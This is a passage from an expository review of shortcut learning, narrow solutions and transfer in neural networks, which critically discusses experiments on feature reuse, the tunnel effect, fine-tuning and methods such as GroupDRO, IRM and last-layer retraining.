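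The simplest network studied has only two neurons. It starts in state (1, 0) and must be in state (0, 1) at time 10. Training 10,000 copies from different random weights produced qualitatively different solutions. In one, the activity settles near the target and stays there. In another, it circles, passing the target repeatedly, and in a third it passes the target once and fades to zero. All of these solutions are correct at time 10, the only moment tested in training, but they differ afterwards.

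A harder task involved timing. The network received a "Ready" pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a "Set" pulse. It then had to wait for the same interval before producing a "Go" pulse. Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks on this task and tested them on longer intervals.

Some networks used one sequence of states to time both intervals. The Ready pulse started a countdown from the longest interval in training, and the Set pulse moved the network back to an earlier point in the same countdown. When Set came much later than in training, the countdown ran out and the network produced its Go pulse before Set arrived. Other networks used separate sequences, and in some of these the activity before Set went round in a loop. A looping network returns to earlier states, so a long interval can leave it in the same state as a shorter one.

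Four types of solution accounted for 93% of the 400 networks. Activity recorded only on the training intervals predicted a network's type better than chance, though it often failed to distinguish two types that differ only after the Go pulse. A network's internal activity therefore gave some warning of how it would fail, which its correct answers in training could not.

The variety of solutions depends on the task and the architecture. The most common solution in a type of network called the GRU never appeared among the 400 standard networks. On another task, which required adding up evidence according to context, the networks differed only in degree. Turner and colleagues suggest that tasks produce fewer kinds of solution when they require an informative output at every moment, because a network then has less freedom between checks.

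### Where does a shortcut sit?

In these recurrent networks, the whole pattern of activity determined how the network failed. A shortcut in an image classifier might be easier to isolate, since it is a single unwanted feature that could be confined to one layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* by training different layers of the same network on different data.

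One experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs with a clearly visible handwritten digit blended into the corner of each. The digit was random in the clean data. In the skewed data it matched the photograph's class, except in about 1 image in 128, where it was random. Mixed networks, in which some layers learned from clean data and the rest from skewed data, were all tested on clean images. The following results for a ResNet-18 are calculated from the reported error rates.

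| Training data for all layers except the last | Training data for the last layer | Errors on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 4.3% |
| Clean | Skewed | about 4% |
| Skewed | Clean | about 9% |
| Skewed | Skewed | 25.3% |

Training the last layer on skewed data did almost no harm when the earlier layers had been trained on clean data, presumably because nothing in the clean data had trained those layers to pass on the digit. When the earlier layers had been trained on skewed data, training the last layer on clean data still avoided about three-quarters of the extra errors. The earlier layers therefore still passed on most of the information needed to recognise the objects, but a last layer that was also trained on skewed data did not use it.

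Tsoy and Konstantinov moved the boundary between clean and skewed layers and found that earlier layers mainly add the shortcut, while later layers mainly lose the useful features. They call this loss "forgetting", although in this example much of it occurs because the last layer makes little use of those features. No single group of layers accounted for the whole effect. Networks also learned the digit shortcut in earlier layers than they learned a correlation between gender and hair colour in photographs of faces.

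It is hard to call a whole network narrow, partly because the layers before the last one may contain features for a better solution even when the network's answers depend on a shortcut.

### Predicting failure from the geometry of features

Tracing a mechanism takes a lot of work, and researchers have to repeat it for each network and task. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, tried to predict failure from a few summary numbers instead, much as a doctor uses blood pressure. They measure the features in a classifier's last hidden layer, using only in-distribution images. The images of each class form a cloud of points there, and the shape of the clouds determines how easily a classifier can separate them:

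$$N_{\rm crit}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})}.$$

$N_{\rm crit}$ is the number of randomly chosen directions needed for at least an even chance of separating the classes with flat boundaries. $P$ is the number of classes, and $R$ is the spread of the clouds relative to their centres. The two measures used for prediction are the effective dimension $D$ and the utility $\Psi$. $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which the clouds vary, with more weight given to the points that matter for separating them. $\Psi$ ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the network squeezes the clouds more than necessary. It approaches 0 if each class collapses to a single point.

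Halving the dimension $D$ halves $N_{\rm crit}$, so a low dimension makes the training classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues found that a low dimension also predicts worse results on new classes. A network that only has to recognise cars can discard the differences between car models, but it would need those differences if its next task were to identify the model.

This pattern appeared in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with various architectures, step sizes and weight penalties. All had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. To measure performance on new classes, the researchers froze each network's features and trained a new final classifier on another dataset. Dimension and utility predicted this performance much more consistently than test accuracy did.

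They then checked the prediction on networks they had not trained. The software library PyTorch offers two sets of ImageNet weights for many architectures, and the second set always has higher ImageNet accuracy. For one RegNet, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.95% with the first set to 80.88% with the second, while the effective dimension fell from 11.06 to 8.60. On a dataset of aircraft types, accuracy fell from 42.75% with the first set to 25.86% with the second.

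Chou and colleagues examined 20 architectures and listed 14 for which the two measures clearly indicated which version would do better, though they give the number as 15 in the text. Each architecture was tested on nine new datasets, and the indicated version did better in 92 of the 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version with higher ImageNet accuracy would have been right in only about a third of the comparisons.

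That is a useful warning about relying on test accuracy, but the 73% makes the geometric measures look better than they are. They favoured the first version in 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing the first version would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The measures beat that figure only because of one architecture, a WideResNet, where they favoured the second version and were right on eight of the nine datasets. On two large vision transformers, they were right on only one and four of the nine. Eight of the 14 architectures also belong to the RegNet family, so the comparisons are far from independent.

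The measures also predict a particular kind of failure, in which the features a network has learned are not useful for another task. The experiments tested this by training a new final classifier for each new dataset, which had new classes. When Chou and colleagues instead tested networks on damaged images of the original classes, with no retraining, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

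## Can a solution be reused on different training data?

The two kinds of test by Chou and colleagues suggest that whether we can reuse a network depends partly on how much of it we keep.

### What the argument against reuse covers

The argument that nobody can reuse a narrow solution has four steps.

1. A network trained on dataset A has learned a narrow solution, so its answers are right only within A's extended training space.
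2. Dataset B contains inputs outside that space.
3. The network therefore gets those inputs wrong.
4. So we cannot reuse the solution on B.

The third step follows from the first two by the definition of a narrow solution, but it applies only to inputs outside the space. If these make up 5% of B, the network may still be right on the other 95%.

The fourth step follows only if reuse means applying the whole solution unchanged. When given 1111, Marcus's network answered 1110, which is the wrong answer but has three of the four digits right. Those three digits could still be useful, and so could the weights that produce them. At least four different practices are called reuse.

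| Kind of reuse | What we keep from A | What we train on B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The whole network | Nothing |
| Frozen features | Every layer except the last | A new output layer |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, as a starting point | Usually every layer |
| Moving components | Some layers or groups of weights | Nothing, or the parts around them |

The argument rules out only reusing a solution unchanged. In the two-feature example, the weights $(1,3)$ gave the wrong answer whenever the shortcut was reversed, but the general feature still reached the output. A new output layer trained on a mixture of ordinary and reversed examples could learn to use it.

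Success also means different things in the four cases. With enough data from B, a network can learn B from almost any starting weights, so a good score after fine-tuning doesn't show that anything learned from A helped. To test that, we need to compare the fine-tuned network with one trained on B from scratch.

### A limit on the error of unchanged reuse

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a classifier moved from A to B without further training. Let $H$ be the set of all classifiers that a network could compute with some setting of its weights. Let $R_P(h)$ and $R_Q(h)$ be the share of wrong answers that classifier $h$ gives on A and on B. Then

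$$R_Q(h)\;\le\;R_P(h)+D+\lambda,$$

$$D=\max_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_P[h\ne h']-\Pr_Q[h\ne h']\Big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h\in H}\big[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\big].$$

$D$ is the largest difference between how often two classifiers disagree on A and how often they disagree on B. The joint error $\lambda$ is the combined error of the single classifier that does best on A and B together. (The published theorem also has a term for the error of estimating $D$ from a limited number of inputs.)

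To prove the limit, let $h^*$ be the best joint classifier. On B, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on B is at most $D$ higher than on A, and on A they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these bounds gives the limit.

The theorem is about yes-or-no answers, but the same reasoning works for Marcus's copying task if we count each four-digit output as one answer. The copying rule and the write-0 rule agree on every even number and disagree on every odd one, so $D=1$. Copying is right on all sixteen numbers, so $\lambda=0$. The limit on the write-0 rule's error is therefore 100%, and the rule does get every odd number wrong.

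Now suppose the network has to treat all four digits alike, as one with shared weights does. It can then only copy every digit, invert every digit, or replace every digit with a constant 0 or 1, so the write-0 rule is no longer in $H$. The largest difference in disagreement falls to $\tfrac18$. Copying and writing all zeros, for example, differ by this amount because they agree only on 0000. A network that copies every even number can then be wrong on at most 12.5% of odd ones. The limit that Zhao and colleagues used for their letter puzzles can't distinguish a network with this restriction from one without it.

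A model trained on A can fail on B because training did not select weights that work on both datasets, or because no such weights exist. The joint error $\lambda$ is small in the first case and large in the second. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of moving a spam filter from one user to another. Suppose two users receive the same emails but label 30% of them differently. Any filter is wrong about each of those emails for one user or the other, so $\lambda=0.3$. A filter that is perfect for the first user is wrong about 30% of the second user's emails because the users disagree, not because the solution is narrow.

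A small $\lambda$ doesn't show that one general rule covers both A and B, however, because a large network can fit them with two unrelated rules if it can tell their inputs apart. Large networks also tend to make $D$ close to 1, in which case the formula rules out very little. The formula doesn't apply to a network that trains further on B, so evidence about the other kinds of reuse has to come from experiments.

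### Which layers are still useful on new data?

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured how well frozen features could be reused, layer by layer. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into two groups of 500, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each group. They then copied the first few layers of one network, froze them, gave the remaining layers new random weights and trained those on the other group. A network trained from scratch on 500 classes was right 62.5% of the time.

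The new network was just as accurate with one or two copied layers. The first layer of such networks detects edges and patches of colour, which are useful for almost any photograph. Accuracy fell slightly with three copied layers and further with four to seven.

The later layers' specificity to the old classes explains only part of this drop. In a control experiment, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from a network trained on the *same* 500 classes and retrained the layers above them. Accuracy still fell when they cut the network in the middle, especially after layers 4 and 5, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during the original training and retraining the upper layers did not restore that fit. Yosinski and colleagues attribute most of the loss at layers 3 to 5 to this effect, and most of the loss at layers 6 and 7 to specialised features.

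The drop in accuracy also depended on how similar the two groups were. With seven copied layers, accuracy fell by about 8 points for the random split and by about 25 points when one group contained man-made objects and the other natural ones. Even then, the copied features worked better than random filters, which left accuracy close to chance when used in three or more layers.

Fitting the original data better can make frozen features less useful on other datasets. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses, then tested them on eight other image datasets. The results for five of the losses on one of these datasets, photographs of car models, show the pattern.

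| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen features | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (the standard loss) | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.60 | 48.3% | 91.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Class separation is one minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between any two images. Distances are measured between features in the layer before the output. With the standard loss, two images of the same class are about 65% as far apart as two random images, compared with only 36% for cosine softmax. The cosine softmax network has therefore discarded more of the detail needed to classify car models.

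To test this explanation, Kornblith and colleagues varied the temperature setting of the cosine loss. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.56 to 0.77. The extra separation left accuracy on ImageNet, the original task, at about 77.6%, but reduced accuracy on cars, the new task, from 45.1% to 25.7%.

Separation is useful when the new task has the same classes as the old one. Label smoothing did slightly better than the standard loss on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, where 25 of the 37 classes correspond directly to ImageNet classes. Features with high separation also did best when Kornblith and colleagues relearned the ImageNet classes from a small set of images. They think these features overfit to the classes rather than to the individual images. An ordinary held-out test can't detect this, because it uses the same classes.

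### The tunnel effect

Some networks seem to discard useful features over many layers. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) attached a linear probe (a single-layer classifier) to every layer of networks trained on small images. In a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on layer 7 reached 95% of the final accuracy. The later layers, which Masarczyk and colleagues call the tunnel, mainly compressed the features until they varied in only about as many directions as there were classes.

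They then trained the probes on ten classes from a different dataset, CIFAR-100. Because each probe learns the new classes, this tests the frozen features, although they call it out-of-distribution generalisation. Accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and fell inside it. Adding layers to a simple network made the tunnel longer without changing where it began. Training on more classes made the tunnel shorter.

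If every large network had a tunnel, taking features from the last hidden layer would generally be a mistake. Harun, Lee and colleagues tested for tunnels in 64 networks with 8,604 probes, using larger images and more varied training conditions (*What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, 2024). For each network and new dataset, they divided the accuracy of a probe on the last hidden layer by that of the best probe on any layer. On average across the new datasets, 39 networks kept less than 80% of their best accuracy, 13 kept 80–90%, 8 kept 90–95%, and 4 kept 95% or more.

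Varied training data helped. Networks trained on randomly cropped and flipped images kept 78% of their best accuracy, compared with 64% for those trained without such changes. Spreading 10,000 training images over 100 classes instead of 10 greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding more images per class had little effect. Deeper networks kept less of their accuracy, with a 17-layer network keeping 69% and a similar 11-layer one keeping 89%.

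Harun and colleagues also examined eight widely used networks pretrained on the full ImageNet. Most had no tunnel, and the two ResNet-50s had weak ones. They therefore revised the hypothesis to say that the tunnel's length depends on the diversity of the training data, and that sufficiently diverse data produce no tunnel. This resembles the effect of task diversity in the regression experiments. However, almost all the evidence on tunnels comes from image classifiers.

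### Does fine-tuning rescue the solution?

Results with frozen features can greatly understate how useful a network is as a starting point, as the last column of the table of losses shows. After fine-tuning, cosine softmax and the standard loss both reached 91.3% on cars, although they had differed by almost 24 points with frozen features. The fine-tuned averages across all eight datasets ranged from 85.1% to 86.4% for the nine losses. Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of loss affected only about the last third of the network, and fine-tuning changes those layers substantially.

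Yosinski and colleagues compared reusing the old weights with training from scratch, which shows whether the old weights help. When they let the copied layers train along with the new ones, accuracy on the second group of classes was on average 1.6 points higher than training from scratch, and 2.1 points higher if they had copied at least five layers. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because networks that started from layers trained on the *same* classes trained for just as long and hardly improved. The second group had about 645,000 images, so the old weights helped even though data were plentiful.

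Most modern practice follows this pattern. Developers pretrain one network on a large dataset and fine-tune it for many purposes, which is strong evidence against a general claim that what a network learns on A is useless on B. But pretraining can fail to supply the knowledge a new task needs, even when the new inputs are entirely familiar.

### An orbit predictor without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in new solar systems ($R^2$ above 0.9999). The simulations used Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies of masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$ is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$.

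They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet instead of its next position. If it had been using Newton's law, a little training should have been enough. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression to search for a formula that described its predicted forces. The search produced a different, wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't contain the distance. The same search found the correct law every time for a model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

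Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. That may be too literal. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are poor, the formula will partly describe their errors, which differ between samples. The comparison is also uneven, because the transformer had to guess each planet's mass while the other model was given it. A small planet's mass cancels out of its own acceleration and barely affects its orbit. The experiment does show that almost perfect orbit prediction didn't make the force easy to learn.

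Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn mainly what they need to predict the next move. They took networks that had learned to predict legal moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones. The networks had lost some of the differences between boards with the same legal moves, much as Kornblith's networks lost differences between examples of the same class. Networks that relied more on the true board also learned new tasks about it better, such as judging which player had more pieces.

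Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure was partly due to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the problem. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no information about which symbols stood for neighbouring places. The same kind of encoding had caused the networks of Marcus and of Brugiapaglia and colleagues to fail. Even after the transformer had trained on 20 billion symbols, a linear probe recovered the true coordinates from its learned representations of the symbols with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely will struggle to compute distances, let alone forces.

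Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep its errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions it could use.

| Past positions visible | Probe for force ($R^2$) | Probe for the shape of the orbit ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Given a long history of positions, the network could fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse that way, but they are enough to work out the next position from the force.

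In the terms of Ben-David's theorem, this suggests that weights suitable for both tasks existed but the original training did not select them. The designers found them by restricting the network, as with weight sharing in the copying task. The restricted network predicted orbits less accurately than networks with long histories. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based solution to cope better with motion unlike anything in training, but they call this speculation. Their experiments also used a simpler dataset than the original, with the same sun in every system. A probe shows that the force is available in the network but doesn't prove that the network uses it.

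### Does training on mathematics help elsewhere?

Fine-tuning can also limit reuse by damaging solutions the network already had. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 publicly available language models trained to reason. Many that did well in mathematics had not improved in other subjects, and some had got worse. The training method was a better predictor of whether a model's gains carried over to other subjects than its size or family.

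To isolate that factor, Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating correct solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward for right answers. Each score below is the average of four benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
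|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks with little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper gives 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Both copies improved by similar amounts in mathematics, but only the one trained with supervised fine-tuning got worse at the tasks with little reasoning. Almost all of its average gain on other reasoning tasks came from a benchmark of planning problems, where its score rose from 10.7 to 68.6. On the other three benchmarks it gained less than one point on average, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning gained about 9.5.

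The losses are mainly evidence of forgetting. They are in skills the model had before it trained on the mathematics problems, so they don't show whether what it learned from those problems was narrow. Some of the lower scores may not reflect lost skills. The supervised copy scored 2.3% on a test of spotting false statements, where guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%, so it probably often failed to answer in the expected form.

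Huan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less. On mathematics problems, it did shift the model's internal activity less, by 8.5 against 19.2 for the other copy. But on the tasks with little reasoning, where the two copies differed most, the shifts were almost equal, at 36.9 and 38.2. Reinforcement learning also changed the probabilities the model gave to each word less, on both reasoning and other tasks, which fits this explanation better. The two copies also differed in who wrote the solutions they trained on, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

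### Can one part of a network serve two purposes?

A person who can add doesn't need separate practice for sums on the left and right of a page. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) tested whether networks also reuse one operation for inputs in different places. They trained networks to calculate $a+b$ and $c+d$, keeping only the last two digits of each result. The two sums were the same task but had separate input and output units.

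To find the weights responsible for $a+b$, they froze the trained network and learned a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. A penalty on kept weights left only those that the sum needed. They then reversed the mask to delete those weights and keep the rest. If the network used one adding mechanism for both sums, $c+d$ should have failed too.

In an ordinary network, accuracy on $a+b$ fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on $c+d$ was still 94%. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, accuracy was 2% on $a+b$ and 100% on $c+d$. The networks had learned addition twice, which is a clear case of what Kumar and colleagues call fracture.

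Weight sharing depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on the operation performed. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply the same two inputs, the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers. To use one adder for two separate pairs of numbers, a network would have to learn to send both pairs to the same weights. The training data didn't require this, since two separate adders gave perfect answers.

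Language models may be more likely to reuse components across tasks, because all their text enters and leaves through the same units. Naganna and colleagues found the same arithmetic neurons active in symbols, words and code. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found sharing between two tasks that look quite different. GPT-2 Medium had to work out which of two people received something in one task, and name the colour of one object in a list in the other. About 78% of the attention heads involved were common to both tasks. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads on the colour task to act more as they did on the other task, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The model therefore already had most of the mechanism it needed for the colour task but did not use it fully.

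Researchers can also move parts between networks. Harun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 50 classes and then on 50 others and saved the later layers (the "tunnel") after each stage. The network from the first stage scored 64.0% on the first classes with its own tunnel, but 37.6% with the tunnel from the second stage. Masarczyk and colleagues had earlier swapped tunnels on CIFAR-10 with no such loss and concluded that the tunnel was not specific to a task. The newer result suggests that this doesn't hold for harder data.

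Parts of different networks fit together more easily with a trainable connection between them. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, joined the early layers of one image network to the late layers of another and trained only a simple layer in between. When the two networks had the same design, the combination lost little or no accuracy, even if one had learned from labels and the other without them. Yosinski and colleagues had lost accuracy when they cut a network in the middle, but their upper layers started from random weights, whereas the late layers in the stitched networks had already learned to work with similar features. Stitching shows that separately trained networks can have compatible parts, but not that those parts work on new data if both networks trained on the same images.

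### Do large networks learn the same features?

If networks trained on different data learned the same features, a network trained on one dataset should be easy to reuse on another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that the features different networks learn are becoming more alike as networks grow. One reason they give is that few ways of representing the world work well for many tasks, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions.

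Huh and colleagues' main new evidence is a comparison of vision models with language models. They checked whether photographs that a vision model places close together have captions that a language model also places close together. Better language models matched vision models more closely. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that means strong agreement obscured by noise or mostly disagreement.

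Later evidence is mixed. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found a way to translate between the lists of numbers that different models use to represent text, without any examples of the same text in both. This would be hard if the models arranged texts in unrelated ways. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity tend to rise with a network's size even without real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still tended to place the same items close together.

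Even if two networks converge strongly, the features they share may not be general. Two networks trained on photographs of cows on grass may represent those photographs in the same way because both rely on the grass to recognize the cows.

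## Does changing the data or the training restore performance?

A network that recognises cows by the grass may have learned nothing useful about cows, or it may have learned their shape and given the grass more weight. Changing the training can help us tell which. If the failures occur because training favours shortcuts, removing that pressure should raise accuracy on examples where the shortcuts give the wrong answer.

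### Giving rare groups more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group that makes up 1% of the examples has little influence on the result. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method that minimises the loss of whichever group the network currently serves worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\hat R_g(\theta).$$

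Here $\hat R_g$ is the training risk on group $g$. Someone has to define the groups beforehand, such as blond men, blond women, dark-haired men and dark-haired women. The method is usually called GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation.

The two-feature example shows why it should help. When the shortcut failed on 10% of the examples, its weight grew at first because the other 90% dominated the updates. If we give both groups the same total weight, the equation for the shortcut's weight becomes

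$$\dot w_2 = 1.5\,e^{-w_1}\big(e^{-3w_2}-e^{3w_2}\big),$$

which is zero at $w_2=0$. The shortcut's weight then never leaves zero.

Sagawa and colleagues found that the method fails on its own in large networks. Such a network can fit every training example, so even the worst group has a training loss near zero, and the errors appear only on new examples. The method fails in a similar way on the earlier problem with private inputs. The shortest weight vector that fits all ten examples puts about 0.17 on the shortcut, and counting the exception ten times doesn't change this, because the vector still has to satisfy the same ten conditions. A strong penalty on large weights, or stopping training early, keeps the network from memorising the rare examples. With either addition, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

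*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) later compared training methods on the CelebA photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair. Accuracy on the worst group was 44.8% with ordinary training and 87.6% with GroupDRO. Both methods used the same photographs and starting weights, so much of the failure came from how ordinary training weighted the examples.

### Looking for what stays the same

GroupDRO needs to know which group each example belongs to. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs only training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. The aim is to find features $h$ for which one output layer $w$ is the best possible in every environment $e$:

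$$\min_{h,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ h)\quad\text{where } w \text{ minimises } R_e(w\circ h)\text{ for each } e.$$

This is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network. The practical version fixes $w$ at 1 and adds a penalty for any environment that would gain from a different value:

$$\min_h\sum_e\left[R_e(h)+\lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\,h)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST to test the method. Color predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, while shape does so 75% of the time in both. A classifier that uses only color should therefore be 90% confident in one environment and 80% in the other, so no single output layer is best for both. A classifier that uses only shape should be 75% confident everywhere.

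If the classifier gives every example a score of $\pm s$, the derivative in the penalty is $s\,(q-p_e)$, where $q=1/(1+e^{-s})$ is the classifier's confidence and $p_e$ is how often the feature is right in environment $e$. The shape classifier has a derivative of zero in both environments at $s=1.10$. The tint classifier needs a compromise, $s=1.73$, which gives a derivative of −0.087 in one environment and +0.087 in the other. The tint classifier still has the lower loss before the penalty is added, so the shape classifier has the lower total only when the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is above about 20.

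The same formula shows two ways the penalty can fail. If the tint agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments, its derivative would also be zero, so the penalty would not detect it. The penalty also vanishes when a network has memorised its training data. If every example has a score of 10 on the correct side, the derivative is smaller than 0.0005 whichever feature the network uses. Kamath and colleagues showed in 2021 that the practical version can miss the stable feature even in very simple problems, and can perform worse than ordinary training.

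Two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, tested such methods more fairly in 2020. Their benchmark, DomainBed, collects image datasets that each cover several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Networks are trained on all domains but one and tested on the remaining one, and every method gets the same search for good settings. No specialised method beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than about a percentage point on average. Some of the gains in earlier papers had probably come from tuning the new method more carefully than the old one.

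The DomainBed and CelebA results are compatible. Blond men are rare in the CelebA training data, but the group labels identify the ones who are there. A network trained only on photographs and cartoons has no sketches to learn from. Recent results are also mixed. In Alavi's comparison on Spawrious, a set of dog pictures with misleading backgrounds, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 55.1% to 80.1% on one version of the task but only from 34.1% to 40.2% on a harder one. Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to examples the network first got wrong, lowered worst-group accuracy on the harder version to 26.6%.

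### Retraining only the last layer

GroupDRO and IRM retrain the whole network, so we can't tell from their successes which part was at fault. In *Last Layer Re-training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and colleagues took a network that already relied on a shortcut and retrained only its output layer, using a small set of examples in which the groups were equally common.

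In Alavi's comparison, training a new last layer did better than GroupDRO on CelebA, with 89.9% worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, which pastes pictures of land birds and water birds onto land or water scenes, worst-group accuracy was 74.1% with ordinary training, 86.3% with GroupDRO and 92.2% with a new last layer. A single layer can only combine features that the earlier layers already compute, so those layers must have represented the birds well, and the old output layer must have given the background too much weight. Much of the narrowness came from how the network weighted its features, as it did in the mixed networks of Tsoy and Konstantinov.

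The networks in these tests started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned some of the useful features before being trained on data with the shortcut. Alavi also trained a network from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border, each of which agreed with the label 95% of the time. Its in-distribution accuracy was 99.2%, but it misclassified every image in which all four shortcuts indicated the wrong label. Retraining the whole network on edited images, in which the shortcuts no longer predicted the label, raised worst-group accuracy to 71.3%, while retraining only the last layer on such images raised it to 19.0%.

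Alavi concludes that this network had never represented the animals. The low score is consistent with that, but it is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the new layer must still have been following shortcuts. The same last-layer method reached 95.7% with a pretrained network and photographs of birds. The two experiments also used different images and shortcuts, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

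### Removing one shortcut of several

Real data usually contain several shortcuts, and people may know about only some of them. Alavi analyzed a simple linear model in which training removes one shortcut and leaves the rest. Each feature adds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ to the score if it points to the right answer and subtracts the same amount if it points to the wrong one, where $p$ is the fraction of training examples in which it pointed to the right answer.

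Suppose a bird's shape indicates the right class 90% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 93%. In log-odds, these cues have weights of 2.20, 2.94 and 2.59. A photograph with a normal background and a misleading watermark scores $2.20+2.94-2.59=2.55$, which is positive, so the classifier gets it right. If we edit the training images so that the background is random, the classifier ignores the background, and the same photograph scores $2.20-2.59=-0.39$. The classifier now gets it wrong because the background no longer offsets the watermark. When both cues mislead, the score rises from −3.33 to −0.39, so the edit improves the worst case but makes the classifier fail on a group it used to get right. Researchers call this trade-off the Whac-a-Mole effect.

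Alavi then tested it on photographs of birds with both shortcuts.

| Shortcuts removed in training | Worst group | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 97.3% | 91.9% |
| Background | 93.4% | 93.5% | – |
| Watermark | 85.8% | – | 86.2% |
| Both | 98.2% | – | – |

Group labels are less useful when there are many shortcuts. In the cat and dog images, all four shortcuts were misleading at once so rarely that 8,000 training images would contain 0.05 such cases on average. GroupDRO therefore had almost no such images to give more weight to, and reached 34.4%.

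Editing works only if the edits are accurate. When 5% of the images with a new background also showed the wrong kind of bird for their label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The best results also relied on edits that people had programmed for these benchmarks. When generative models made the edits instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 93.5% to 80.0%, and on CelebA it was slightly lower than with ordinary training. In language, rewriting MNLI sentences in twelve ways raised accuracy on HANS, the test of word-overlap shortcuts, only from 59.0% to 64.7%.

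### Imitation or reward?

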